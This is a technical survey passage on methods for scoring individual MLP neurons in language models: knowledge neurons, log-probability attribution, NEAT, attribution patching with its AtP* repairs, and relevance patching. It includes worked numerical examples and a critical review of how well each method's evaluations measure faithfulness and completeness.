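The facts came from ParaRel, a dataset of paraphrased templates. Dai and colleagues used 34 relations with an average of 8.63 templates each, which gave 253,448 prompts for 27,738 facts. They suppressed each fact's neurons by setting their activations to zero, or amplified them by doubling those activations. As a baseline, they selected neurons by raw activation and applied the same filters.

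| | Integrated gradients | Raw activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Change in the right answer's probability, neurons suppressed | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change in the right answer's probability, neurons amplified | +31.17% | −1.27% |

The changes are relative, so a 29% fall lowers a probability of 0.60 to 0.43, which may well leave the right answer ranked first.

The baseline, a neuron's raw activation, was easy to beat. It does not depend on which answer the experimenter asks about, and it had predicted the effects of ablation poorly in the 2018 tests of conductance. Gradient times activation did best in those tests, but Dai and colleagues did not use it as a baseline. Their scores also estimate roughly what the suppression test measures, so some success was to be expected.

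Two other experiments give independent support. Dai and colleagues collected web texts that mention both parts of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, and masked the answer. The fact's neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on these texts and 0.019 on texts that mention only the first part. They also tried to change facts by editing the neurons' columns in the down-projection, subtracting the old answer's embedding and adding eight times the new answer's. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, while the same edit to random neurons never succeeded.

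These experiments show that the neurons influence the answer, but they do not measure faithfulness, because nobody ablated the other neurons to see whether four knowledge neurons could produce the answer alone. They do not measure completeness either. Suppressing the neurons left 71% of the answer's probability on average, but computing completeness also requires the probability that remains when every neuron is ablated. Without that number, we cannot tell how much of the 71% came from other neurons and how much from attention. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the interactions between knowledge neurons remain underexplored.

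One such interaction is redundancy. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, looked for pairs of neurons where suppressing either one hardly lowers the answer's probability but suppressing both lowers it a lot. They found such pairs, which they called degenerate knowledge neurons, in BERT, GPT-2 and two multilingual models. The pairs behave like the OR gates of circuit research. However, they searched only among neurons that the attribution method had already selected, so they could not find substitutes outside that set.

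### Facts or patterns of words

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, questioned whether the neurons store knowledge. They ran the same procedure on grammar, using BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence is correct and the other contains a small error. For example, "Carl cures those horses" is paired with "Carl cures that horses". Across 1,000 such pairs, the method identified one BERT neuron for plural determiners and another for singular ones. It identified the plural neuron for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun, and never for "this" or "that".

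Grammatical number was about as localised as a fact by the measures Dai and colleagues used, and its neurons were in the same top layers. A few influential neurons can therefore be found for grammar as well as for facts. Suppressing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but more often goes with a plural one. Niu and colleagues concluded that the neurons hold patterns of word use rather than knowledge.

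They also argue that the effect is small, since editing the neurons shifted probabilities but rarely changed which word BERT preferred. On the determiner task, accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8%, the largest drop among the four agreement tasks they list. For facts, they cite an evaluation by Yao and colleagues in which edits to knowledge neurons produced the intended new answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

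Reversing a confident preference is a demanding test, and a neuron can matter a good deal without passing it. But the selected neurons are not a complete set, because BERT could still choose the right determiner almost every time without them. Most of what it needs for that choice must lie elsewhere. Niu and colleagues similarly conclude that the rest of the model determines the final choice.

They also tested ROME, a 2022 method that edits a fact by rewriting MLP weights. The edited models gave the requested answer in over 96% of cases, but the edits did not carry over to equivalent statements. After an edit that changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After an edit that made it answer that people with a toothache should see a lawyer, it still answered that people with tooth pain should see a dentist. This is evidence against the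 idea that the edited weights hold a fact in a general form. It is less relevant to the neuron scores, which ROME does not use.

The closest thing to a reply came from a different group, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), who conceded part of the criticism in *Knowledge Localization*. They scored the neurons for several phrasings of each fact and measured how much the selections overlapped. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, 77% of facts had inconsistent neurons under all three attribution methods tested. With Dai and colleagues' method, only about 3% of the neurons selected for such a fact were selected for more than one phrasing. Chen and colleagues therefore propose that neurons belong to a query rather than to a fact, and that attention selects which of them to use.

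This is a problem for the paraphrase filter, which relies on the assumption that a fact has a core of neurons common to all its phrasings. If each phrasing uses mostly its own neurons, the filter discards most of what produces any given answer. But keeping them all makes erasure more damaging to the model. When Chen and colleagues erased the neurons for every phrasing of an inconsistent fact, the Llama model's perplexity on ordinary text (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) rose by 105%. Erasing the neurons for a single phrasing raised it by only 5%, but the effect seldom carried over to the other phrasings.

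In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) applied the method to the last layer of GPT-2 small and got the opposite of the expected result. Zeroing the 20 top-scoring neurons for each of 20 factual prompts raised the right answer's probability by 8.0 percentage points on average, with increases on 17 of the prompts. Eight of the neurons were among the top 20 for at least 16 prompts, so they are unlikely to store individual facts. Balogh thinks they control how far the layer changes a prediction that attention has already formed. Zeroing a neuron with a high positive score should lower the answer's probability, so the ranking may have included neurons with large negative scores, or zeroing neurons together may have a different effect from zeroing them one at a time. The experiment covers one layer of one small model, and Balogh leaves open whether BERT works the same way.

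Whether MLPs store facts is still disputed. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) counts knowledge neurons, along with later work on editing, as strong evidence that they do. Suppression cannot settle the dispute, because zeroing a neuron that stores a fact can have the same effect on the answer as zeroing one that helps retrieve the fact from elsewhere.

### Scoring by log probability

Integrated gradients needs many passes for each prompt, which is expensive in a large model. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, proposed a score that needs one forward pass and no gradients. Take the residual stream x just before an MLP adds its output. A neuron with activation m adds m times its column v of the down-projection. For the right answer t, the score is

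score = log p(t | x + mv) − log p(t | x).

The probabilities come from applying the model's final matrix and softmax directly to x and x + mv, skipping the remaining layers. Suppose there are four possible tokens and x gives them logits of 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the first token has a probability of 0.03. A neuron that adds 3 to that token's logit and 1 to each of the others raises its probability to 0.20, so the neuron's score for that token is about 1.8. A neuron that adds 1 to all four logits scores 0 because it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

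Yu and Ananiadou also tried scoring neurons by the plain increase in probability, without the logarithm. In Llama-7B, this selected neurons only from the last nine of the 32 layers, because the answer's probability rises mostly near the end. The log probability starts to rise earlier, and the score based on it selected neurons from layer 17 onwards.

Skipping the later layers means the score takes little compute, but it then covers only a neuron's direct effect on the output. An early neuron that acts mainly by activating a later one scores low. Yu and Ananiadou therefore use a second score for these early neurons, which they call query neurons. It multiplies the vector that an early neuron writes by the input weights of a later, high-scoring neuron to estimate how strongly the first would activate the second.

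They tested the main score on questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months, using only those the models could answer reasonably well. Zeroing the ten top-scoring MLP neurons for each question cut the average probability of the right answer from 7.1% to 3.4% in GPT-2 large and from 21.5% to 9.2% in Llama-7B. This was the largest drop among eight scores that need no gradients. Some of the other scores came close. Ranking neurons by the plain increase in probability, for example, cut the average to 3.7% and 10.0%. Zeroing the ten neurons with the largest activations slightly raised the probability in both models.

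In a larger intervention, Yu and Ananiadou zeroed 100 MLP neurons and 200 coordinates inside attention heads for each question, and the answer's probability fell by over 99% in both models. Zeroing the same number of units at random lowered it by 0.14%. This suggests that little of the behaviour survives without the selected units, as completeness requires.

Faithfulness is more doubtful. For questions about languages in Llama-7B, the top 100 MLP neurons account for only about 8% of the support for the right answer. Their scores add up to 6.4, while all the positive scores add up to 77.4. Negative scores cancel most of the positive ones, so the total for all neurons is 2.5. Yu and Ananiadou note that the totals for the top 100 and for all neurons are similar, but they did not test whether the top 100 could produce the right answer without the thousands of other neurons that push for and against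 it.

### From facts to concepts

Both methods score neurons for one prompt at a time. *NEAT* (Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra, 2025) scores them for a whole concept, such as hate speech. It runs 2,000 hateful comments through GPT-2 large and averages the last layer's vectors over all tokens and comments. It then feeds this concept vector back into the model as if it were the embedding of a single token. To score a neuron, it zeroes the neuron's column of the down-projection and reads the layer's output directly through the final matrix, again skipping the later layers. The score is the total change, ignoring sign, in the log probabilities of a list of hateful words, so a neuron that suppresses these words can score as highly as one that promotes them.

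NEAT needs less computation because it scores each neuron once for the concept instead of once for each example. GPT-2 large has 184,320 MLP neurons, so scoring them all on 2,000 examples would require about 369 million neuron evaluations. NEAT needs 184,320, plus the 2,000 forward passes that build the vector. However, its input is artificial, because in normal use GPT-2 never receives an average of its own final vectors as an embedding. The neurons that respond to this average may not be the ones that respond to hateful text.

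| Method | Computation | Neurons zeroed | Probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | 20 gradient steps along the path for each prompt | about 4 | fell by 29% in BERT |
| Yu and Ananiadou | one forward pass for each prompt, then a read-out for each neuron | 10 | fell by 52% in GPT-2 large and 57% in Llama-7B |
| Kavuri and colleagues | one forward pass for each example, then one read-out per neuron for the whole concept | 10 | fell to 0.0005% in GPT-2 large |

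The tests used different models and prompts, so the last column can't be used to rank the methods. Neither Yu and Ananiadou nor Kavuri and colleagues made a comparison with gradient methods, which Yu and Ananiadou list as a limitation of their work. Kavuri and colleagues used the log-probability score as a baseline, but they describe it as the effect of ablating a neuron on the model's top prediction, which differs from the original formula.

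NEAT's result on hate speech looks like general damage to the model. The test measured how well GPT-2 predicted the last token of each of ten hateful sentences, which came from the same sample used to compute the concept vector. With NEAT's ten neurons zeroed, the average probability of that token was lower than a uniform guess over GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens. Kavuri and colleagues did not test harmless sentences, so we do not know whether the model could still predict ordinary text.

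In a more specific test on gender, the model read short biographies and had to favour either masculine or feminine words. Zeroing 11 neurons that NEAT had linked to male stereotypes cut its accuracy on men from 98% to 5%, while accuracy on women rose from 95% to 99%. Zeroing neurons for female stereotypes had the reverse effect. Zeroing random neurons would probably not produce such a clean reversal. But with only two possible answers, a model that almost always chooses "female" will do well on women, so its high accuracy there does not show that it can still recognise them.

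In a third test, GPT-2 large chose between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences about Indian society. It preferred the stereotypical sentence in 61.3% of 561 pairs, and zeroing 11 neurons lowered this to about 50%. Kavuri and colleagues interpret the drop as evidence that the bias was removed, but a model choosing at random would also score 50%.

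## Attribution patching: one gradient in place of many interventions

To find knowledge neurons in BERT, Dai and colleagues took twenty gradient steps per prompt and compared each neuron's activation with zero. Attribution patching uses a single gradient and compares the activation with its value on a counterfactual input. Nanda introduced the method in *Attribution Patching* as a quick way to find activations worth testing with a real patch.

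Nanda calculates that individually patching every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL would take about 30,000 times as much computation as attribution patching, which needs two forward passes and one backward pass. By the same calculation, patching every neuron would take about 7.7 million times as much.

Nanda compared the estimates with real patches on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. The estimates were close to the true effects for the outputs of attention heads and most layers, but poor for the first MLP and the residual stream as a whole. One cause is layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a fixed size before each layer, so the derivative along the stream's own direction is zero. When a patch replaces the whole stream, the estimate therefore leaves out the effect of removing the old content. This matters much less for a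 single neuron, which contributes only a small part of the stream.

Nanda guessed that attribution patching would work badly for circuits that rely heavily on MLPs, and recommended using it to generate hypotheses for stricter experiments to test. If the estimate ranks an unimportant component too high, researchers will soon find the mistake when they actually patch it, but they may never patch an important component that is ranked too low.

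### Two ways to miss a component

In March 2024, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the first systematic comparison of these estimates with true activation patching. They found two situations in which the gradient badly underestimates an effect.

The first occurs in attention. An attention head takes a weighted average of information from the tokens so far. To get the weights, it takes the dot product of the current token's query vector with each token's key vector, then applies a softmax. When one weight is close to 1, small changes to the query or key barely change it, so the gradient is close to zero. Integrated gradients was meant to handle this kind of saturation.

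Suppose a token has an attention weight of 0.9975. If only its key changes, the softmax acts as a sigmoid. Its input here is 6, where its slope is 0.00247. If a patch lowers the input to −1, the weight falls to 0.27, a change of −0.73. The gradient-based estimate of this change is −7 × 0.00247 = −0.017, about 42 times too small.

The second failure is cancellation, and it affects neurons too. A neuron can influence the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later layers do. Suppose that patching a neuron changes the metric by +2.0 directly and by −1.8 indirectly, for a total of +0.2. If the gradient gets the direct effect right but overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 2.0 − 1.98 = 0.02, which is 90% too low.

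### Recomputing the softmax and dropping gradients

Kramár and colleagues made one repair for each failure and called the resulting method AtP\*. The repair for saturation computes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. For queries, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and save the queries.
2. Run it on the original prompt and save the keys and attention weights.
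3. Combine the counterfactual queries with the original keys and apply the softmax, which gives the weights that each patch would really produce.
4. Multiply the change in the weights by the gradient of the metric with respect to the weights.

Keys are harder because each one affects the weights at every later position. Recomputing them all separately takes time proportional to the cube of the prompt's length. But a new key changes only one input to each softmax, and the other weights all grow or shrink by the same factor. Using this fact makes the time proportional to the square of the length, and the repair for all queries and keys then takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

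If moving all the attention away from the token in the example would lower the metric by 2, the repaired score is −1.46, while the plain one is −0.03. But the repair changes only the scores of queries and keys. A neuron that works by changing a later head's attention still gets its score from the gradient through the softmax, so saturation can hide its effect.

GradDrop addresses cancellation by running the backward pass once for each layer, each time zeroing the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream. This is equivalent to holding the layer's output at its original value. If the negative path runs through that layer, it no longer cancels the positive path. GradDrop then averages the absolute values of the estimates, dividing by L − 1 rather than the number of layers L because dropping the neuron's own layer always gives zero.

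Suppose the neuron above sits in a ten-layer model and its whole indirect effect passes through one later layer. Dropping that layer gives an estimate of 2.0, dropping the neuron's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other eight gives 0.02. The score is (2.0 + 8 × 0.02) / 9 = 0.24, close to the true 0.2. Taking absolute values removes the sign, so GradDrop can show that a neuron matters but not whether it supports the right answer.

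GradDrop adds L backward passes, though reusing intermediate results reduces this to the equivalent of (L + 1)/2. For a 32-layer model, that is 16.5 passes instead of 32.

### Results for neurons and for attention

Kramár and colleagues tested four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, using the negative log probability of the correct token as their metric. They measured how many forward passes it took to find the components with the largest true effects. This count included the compute for the estimates and for the exact patches needed to check the candidates in order of score.

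For neurons, they used three sets of prompt pairs. The first was a single pair in which the model names the country that Barcelona or Beijing is in. The second was a single pair of unrelated passages from ordinary text. The third had 100 pairs in which the model chooses between "a" and "an" before a noun such as "boat" or "apple".

On the city pair, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the neurons that the plain estimate had missed most badly in the 12-billion-parameter model. Two of the three highlighted neurons had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, compared with a median ratio of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. These high ratios are a sign that direct and indirect effects partly cancelled. The third neuron had no direct effect, so its low score needs another explanation, perhaps two indirect paths that cancelled each other.

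Such misses were rare. The method was only somewhat less effective on the unrelated passages, where a patch disturbs many parts of the model. GradDrop helped less on the "a" or "an" prompts, because a neuron whose effects along different paths cancel on one prompt pair often shows an effect on another. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend AtP\* for single prompt pairs, but the plain estimate for neurons when there are many pairs.

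They scored attention separately, treating each head's queries, keys, values and outputs as different components. The prompts were a single pair and a set of 120 pairs for indirect object identification, plus the same pair of unrelated passages. Many of the components that the plain estimate missed, including on the city pair, were queries and keys whose patches strongly changed the attention weights. Recomputing the softmax corrected most of these misses and remained useful over many prompts, so they recommend keeping it for attention and leaving out GradDrop.

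AtP\* did noticeably worse on the 120 pairs when the true effects were measured with the reverse experiment, which restores original activations in a run on the counterfactual prompt. Kramár and colleagues had no satisfactory explanation for the drop. Nanda's post used this reverse direction, so the results from Kramár and colleagues may not apply fully to the original form of the method.

### Patching groups instead

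The alternatives in the comparison used real patches but were designed to need fewer of them. The simplest patched components one at a time in random order. The others patched groups, on the assumption that a group's effect is roughly the sum of its members' effects.

In subsampling, the experimenter patches many random groups of components, and each component has a 1% or 3% chance of being in any group. A component's score is the average effect of the groups that include it minus the average effect of those that do not. The Blocks method divides the components into fixed groups, patches each group once, and then searches the most influential groups member by member. A hierarchical version nests small groups inside larger ones to narrow the search in stages.

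The group methods beat patching in random order, but attribution patching beat them all. Unlike the other group methods, subsampling can use a different prompt pair for each random group, so the compute it needs does not grow with the number of prompts in the same way.

### Bounding the effect of a missed component

Subsampling also gave Kramár and colleagues a way to check AtP\* without patching every component. They set aside the 1,024 components with the highest AtP\* scores and asked how large an effect any remaining component could have. For each remaining component, they used Welch's t-test, a standard test for the difference between two averages, to compare the groups that contained it with those that did not.

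The test's null hypothesis is that the component has an effect of at least θ, rather than no effect, so rejecting it means that the effect is probably smaller than θ. Suppose the average effect is 0.31 for groups with a certain neuron and 0.30 for groups without it, and the standard error of the difference is 0.01. The observed difference of 0.01 is four standard errors below 0.05 but only one below 0.02, so we can confidently reject an effect of 0.05 but not one of 0.02. The bound is the smallest θ that we can reject for every remaining component at a chosen confidence level, such as 99%.

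More samples make the bound tighter. In one test with a large missed effect, the bound settled near that effect fairly early. The guarantee assumes that effects roughly add up and that the groups' effects are approximately normally distributed. It also covers only components acting alone, so a thousand components below the bound could still have a large effect together.

### How accurate the estimates are for neurons

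Kramár and colleagues studied rankings and did not report how close the estimated sizes were to the true ones. Zhang and colleagues measured this in October 2026 by patching every neuron in three layers of Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 14,336 neurons per layer. They summed the absolute errors and divided the total by the sum of the true absolute effects. By this measure, the plain estimate was off by 1.5% on indirect object identification, 1.8% on facts and 1.4% on subject–verb agreement.

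They then took exact measurements of the 256 neurons with the largest estimates, which reduced the errors to 1.3%, 1.7% and 0.9%. Using AtP\* to choose the 256 lowered these errors by about 0.01 percentage points at most. After the exact measurements, the ten most important neurons in a layer were almost always at the top of the list, so there were few missed neurons for GradDrop to find.

The remaining errors tended to have the same sign within a prompt, so Zhang and colleagues measured a representative sample of 64 neurons and added the sample's median error to the estimate for every neuron they had not measured. For the same running time, this cut the average error by 17% to 26%.

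Neurons seem to be an unusually easy case. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found much larger errors for attention heads, although it used a different measure. For the five heads with the largest effects in Llama 3.1 8B, the average error was 19.8% of the range of true effects on indirect object identification and 53.2% on facts. Adding a second-order term, which accounts for curvature and needs one more backward pass, reduced these errors to 8.4% and 50.5%.

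The same correction cut errors by 56% to 67% for the values that enter an MLP's nonlinearity, but by only 2% to 7% for neurons, which come after it. This fits Kramár and colleagues' earlier choice to score neurons after the nonlinearity. A patch has the same true effect on either side of the nonlinearity, but the metric is closer to linear in the value after it.

The effects of whole layers can be even harder to estimate, and accuracy varies between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimated and true effects for layers of two models that control robots. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7. In π0.5, changing the direction in an instruction had a negative true effect, but attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of any change tested.

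### What single patches leave out

All these comparisons treat the effect of patching one component as the ground truth. An accurate estimate therefore has the same errors as patching. For example, it gives each of two redundant neurons a score of zero.

Even when every estimate is exact, the scores may not add up to the effect of a joint patch. If the metric is a × b and a patch takes either neuron from 1 to 0, both scores are exactly −1, but patching both neurons lowers the metric by only 1. The missing +1 comes from the interaction between the neurons, which in a second-order expansion is

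(change in a) × (change in b) × ∂²m/∂a∂b.

This term belongs to the pair, so a score for one neuron cannot include it. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has about 105 billion pairs of neurons, even before counting token positions, so computing the term for every pair is impractical. Zhang and Wang leave these terms out and acknowledge that better scores for individual components do not show whether a circuit is complete.

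Some redundancy appears only when an earlier component is removed and a later one changes its behaviour to compensate. Kramár and colleagues think GradDrop may help a little with this, because one of its backward passes blocks the later component's response. They did not test this by ablating groups of highly ranked neurons, so their results do not measure faithfulness or completeness.

### Neurons for language and reasoning

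The 2024 repairs have not replaced the plain estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used it to score the connections between components and pruned the lowest-scoring connections. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, cite that work for their method but score MLP neurons instead of connections. They asked whether language models, like human brains, use separate parts for different kinds of thinking.

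Han and colleagues used six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters and 46 tasks across four domains, which were language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of matched prompts with different correct answers, such as two additions that differ in one number. They scored every neuron at the last token of the prompt, summed its scores over all examples, and kept the highest-scoring 0.1%. This gave between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons per task, depending on the model.

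They measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of shared neurons by the number selected for either task. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. With 2,000 neurons per task, these figures correspond to about 457 and 117 shared neurons, while two random selections would share about two. Even tasks in different domains therefore share far more neurons than chance would produce, though most of their neurons are separate.

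Because the scores only approximate causal effects, Han and colleagues also ran ablations. They took the neurons selected for one task, ran the model on a second task, and replaced those neurons' activations with their activations on the second task's counterfactual prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% when the two tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5% when they were not.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
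|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Formal reasoning raises the overall average because it has 20 of the 46 tasks and accounts for 380 of the 580 same-domain comparisons. If each domain counted equally, the average drop would be 19.1%. The contrast holds in every domain but is much weaker for social reasoning than for language.

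Shared vocabulary is unlikely to explain the whole pattern of overlap, even though social tasks mention people and physical tasks mention objects. Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2, which cannot do the reasoning tasks. The analysis separated language from the rest but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. Similar answers could still explain part of the pattern, because the scores come from the last token before the answer, and all nine arithmetic tasks end in a number.

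The ablations are good evidence that the selected neurons matter and that their effects are fairly specific to a domain. They do not show that 0.1% of the neurons are enough to perform a task, because Han and colleagues never ablated the other 99.9%. They also left out the results of ablating a task's own neurons, because some effect on that task was certain. The size of that effect would have helped to show how much of the task depends on neurons outside the selection.

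## Relevance patching: changing the backward pass

Attribution patching multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by the gradient of the metric. Relevance patching (RelP) multiplies the same change by a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older method for explaining a network's output. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues published RelP in August 2025. Arora and colleagues developed the same method at about the same time and were the first to apply it to single MLP neurons. RelP and attribution patching both take two forward passes and one backward pass, but RelP treats nonlinear operations differently in the backward pass.

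### Passing relevance backward

Sebastian Bach and colleagues designed LRP in 2015 to identify which pixels contributed to an image classifier's prediction. The method starts with the number to be explained, such as a logit difference, and divides it among the units of the last layer. It then divides each unit's share, called its relevance, among the units of the previous layer, and so on back to the input. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted LRP to transformers to measure the relevance of attention heads. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations for transformers left out the MLP blocks, which contain the neurons.

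A unit passes relevance to its inputs in proportion to their contributions. Suppose a unit has the value z = 3a − 2b, with a = 2 and b = 1. The contributions are 6 and −2, so z = 4. If the unit's relevance is 2, a receives 6/4 of it, or 3, and b receives −2/4 of it, or −1. The shares add up to 2, so relevance is conserved.

A unit's relevance can also be written as its activation times a propagation coefficient ρ. In the example, ρ is 2/4 = 0.5 for z, 3/2 = 1.5 for a and −1 for b. The values for a and b are z's coefficient, 0.5, times the weights 3 and −2, as ordinary backpropagation would compute them. LRP and the gradient therefore follow the same rule at linear layers and differ only at nonlinear operations.

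RelP puts this coefficient where attribution patching has the gradient:

effect(v) ≈ (v(x′) − v(x)) × ρ_v,

with ρ_v computed on the original input x. When there is no counterfactual prompt, Arora and colleagues compare the activation with zero instead, which gives the score v(x) × ρ_v.

### The rules for a transformer

In practice, RelP is ordinary backpropagation with some quantities marked as constants. The forward pass does not change, so every activation and logit is the same as in the unmodified model. Arora and colleagues also run their ablation tests on the original model, so a bad rule for the backward pass can produce a bad ranking of neurons but cannot make a bad circuit look faithful.

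The first rule applies to normalisation. Because normalisation rescales the residual stream, gradient times activation sums to almost zero over the whole stream. RelP treats the number the stream is divided by as a constant, which makes the operation linear.

A similar rule for attention freezes the attention weights, which makes a head's output linear in its value vectors. Both rules come from *XAI for Transformers* (2022), which identified attention heads and normalisation as the main reasons gradient explanations of transformers are unreliable.

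RelP replaces the slope of an activation function with the ratio of its output to its input. For SiLU, freezing the sigmoid does this. At z = −1.28, SiLU is at its minimum of −0.28 and its slope is 0, so a gradient-based score for z is 0. The ratio is 0.22, which gives z a score of −1.28 × 0.22 = −0.28, the whole output. The ratio also works where a function is saturated. For 1 − ReLU(1 − h) at h = 2, the ratio is 1/2 and the score is 2 × 1/2 = 1, the same as with integrated gradients.

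Linear layers need no change. The remaining operation is the multiplication in a gated MLP, where RelP halves the gradient.

### Why the gradient is halved

With the sigmoid frozen at s, a neuron in a gated MLP has the activation

h = s × g × u,

where g is the gate projection and u is the up-projection. Both are weighted sums of the same input vector x. If s = 0.9, g = 2 and u = 3, the activation is 5.4.

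The gradient counts this product twice. Through the gate, gradient times value is (0.9 × 3) × 2 = 5.4. Through the up-projection, it is (0.9 × 2) × 3 = 5.4. The total is 10.8. In terms of the input vector, the product rule gives

Σ_i x_i × ∂h/∂x_i = s × (u × g + g × u) = 2h.

Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions gives the same result. Doubling x doubles both g and u, so h grows fourfold and is a function of degree 2. For a function of degree k, input times gradient sums to k times the function. Halving the gradient through the multiplication restores 5.4. Without this correction, relevance would double at every gated MLP on a path, and a path through ten of them would receive 1,024 times the correct relevance.

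*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi et al., 2024) derives equal shares from Shapley values, which average an input's contribution over every order of switching the inputs on. If g goes from 0 to 2 first, the product stays at 0 until u is switched on, so u gets all the credit. In the opposite order g gets all of it, so on average each gets half, or 2.7.

The neuron is the product h, so the halving in its own layer does not affect its score. The halving does affect the scores of everything earlier in the model, including neurons in earlier layers.

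### Where conservation stops

Arora and colleagues prove that RelP conserves relevance when the baseline is zero and the layers have no bias terms. Llama 3's MLPs have no biases, but GPT-2's and Pythia's do. If 1 of the up-projection's 3 in the example came from a bias and the other 2 from the input, the input's total would be 0.9 × (2 × 3 + 2 × 2) = 9. Halving this gives 4.5, which is 0.9 less than the activation.

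Achtibat and colleagues treat the shortfall as the relevance of the bias, so no relevance is lost. Assigning it to the inputs instead can give relevance to an input of zero, and the next step then divides that relevance by zero or a number close to it. When they did this for the softmax on one prompt, relevance scores reached about 10¹⁵, compared with scores between −4 and 4 under their own rule.

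Conservation can also fail when the score uses the difference between two prompts. Suppose the metric is the activation itself, and the counterfactual prompt lowers the gate from 2 to 1, leaves the up-projection at 3, and lowers the sigmoid from 0.9 to 0.7. The activation falls from 5.4 to 2.1, so the neuron's score, original minus counterfactual, is 3.3. One step further back in the backward pass, the gate's score is (2 − 1) × (0.9 × 3) / 2 = 1.35, and the up-projection's is 0 because it has not changed. These scores sum to 1.35, less than half of the neuron's score.

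The gate's score is too low because RelP held the sigmoid constant although it changed, and because the half rule assigned half of the credit to an input that did not change. Without halving, the gate would score 2.7, which is closer to the true 3.3. The half rule is exact when both factors go to zero together, but a counterfactual prompt seldom sends both to zero.

The proof therefore does not support the paired version, which needs its own experimental evidence. The paired scores may still be useful, since a ranking can be good even if its scores have the wrong total.

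### Agreement with activation patching

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and attribution patching with real activation patches on indirect object identification. They built 100 pairs of prompts in which the second prompt swaps the subject and the indirect object. In eight models, they scored the residual stream and the outputs of attention and MLP layers, then computed the Pearson correlation between each method's scores and the effects of the real patches. The first number in each cell is for attribution patching and the second is for RelP.

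| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.753 → 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 → 0.993 | 0.961 → 0.982 | 0.671 → 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.740 → 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 → 0.967 | 0.981 → 0.986 | 0.728 → 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 → 0.948 | 0.879 → 0.903 | 0.695 → 0.874 |
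| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 → 0.981 | 0.933 → 0.965 | 0.684 → 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.230 → 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.391 → 0.769 |

For MLP outputs, RelP did much better than attribution patching in GPT-2 Large, where attribution patching was almost uncorrelated with the true effects. For attention outputs, the two methods' correlations differed by about 0.03 or less in six of the eight models, and RelP was slightly worse in GPT-2 Small. Qwen2-7B, the largest model, had the lowest RelP correlations in all three columns, so it is unclear how well RelP works in larger models.

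Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested only some of the rules. They list freezing the attention weights as an option but did not do it in any model. GPT-2 and Pythia have no gates, so the half rule did not apply to them either. The jump from 0.006 to 0.956 therefore comes from the rules for normalisation and activation functions. The correlation for MLP outputs rose by between 0.04 and 0.26 in the three models with gates, and by at least 0.44 in the other five.

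More importantly for neurons, each score in this test covers a whole component. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues summed the scores over all the coordinates of an MLP's output vector, so errors on individual coordinates could cancel. These coordinates are also not neurons. Correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so scores that were all half the true effects would still have a correlation of 1 with them.

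RelP may help less with single neurons, because Zhang and colleagues found that plain attribution patching is already accurate for them. However, Arora and colleagues still got smaller faithful circuits from RelP than from integrated gradients. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) applies the zero-baseline version to neurons in Pythia models, but uses the scores only to generate hypotheses, which are then checked by intervening on the neurons.

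The choice of method affects which neurons rank highest. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared RelP with IG-inputs on six tasks in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the top 10% of neurons, then kept those selected in at least half of the examples. For the same task, only 16% of the neurons chosen by either method were chosen by both. Two sets of 1,000 neurons with that overlap would share about 276.

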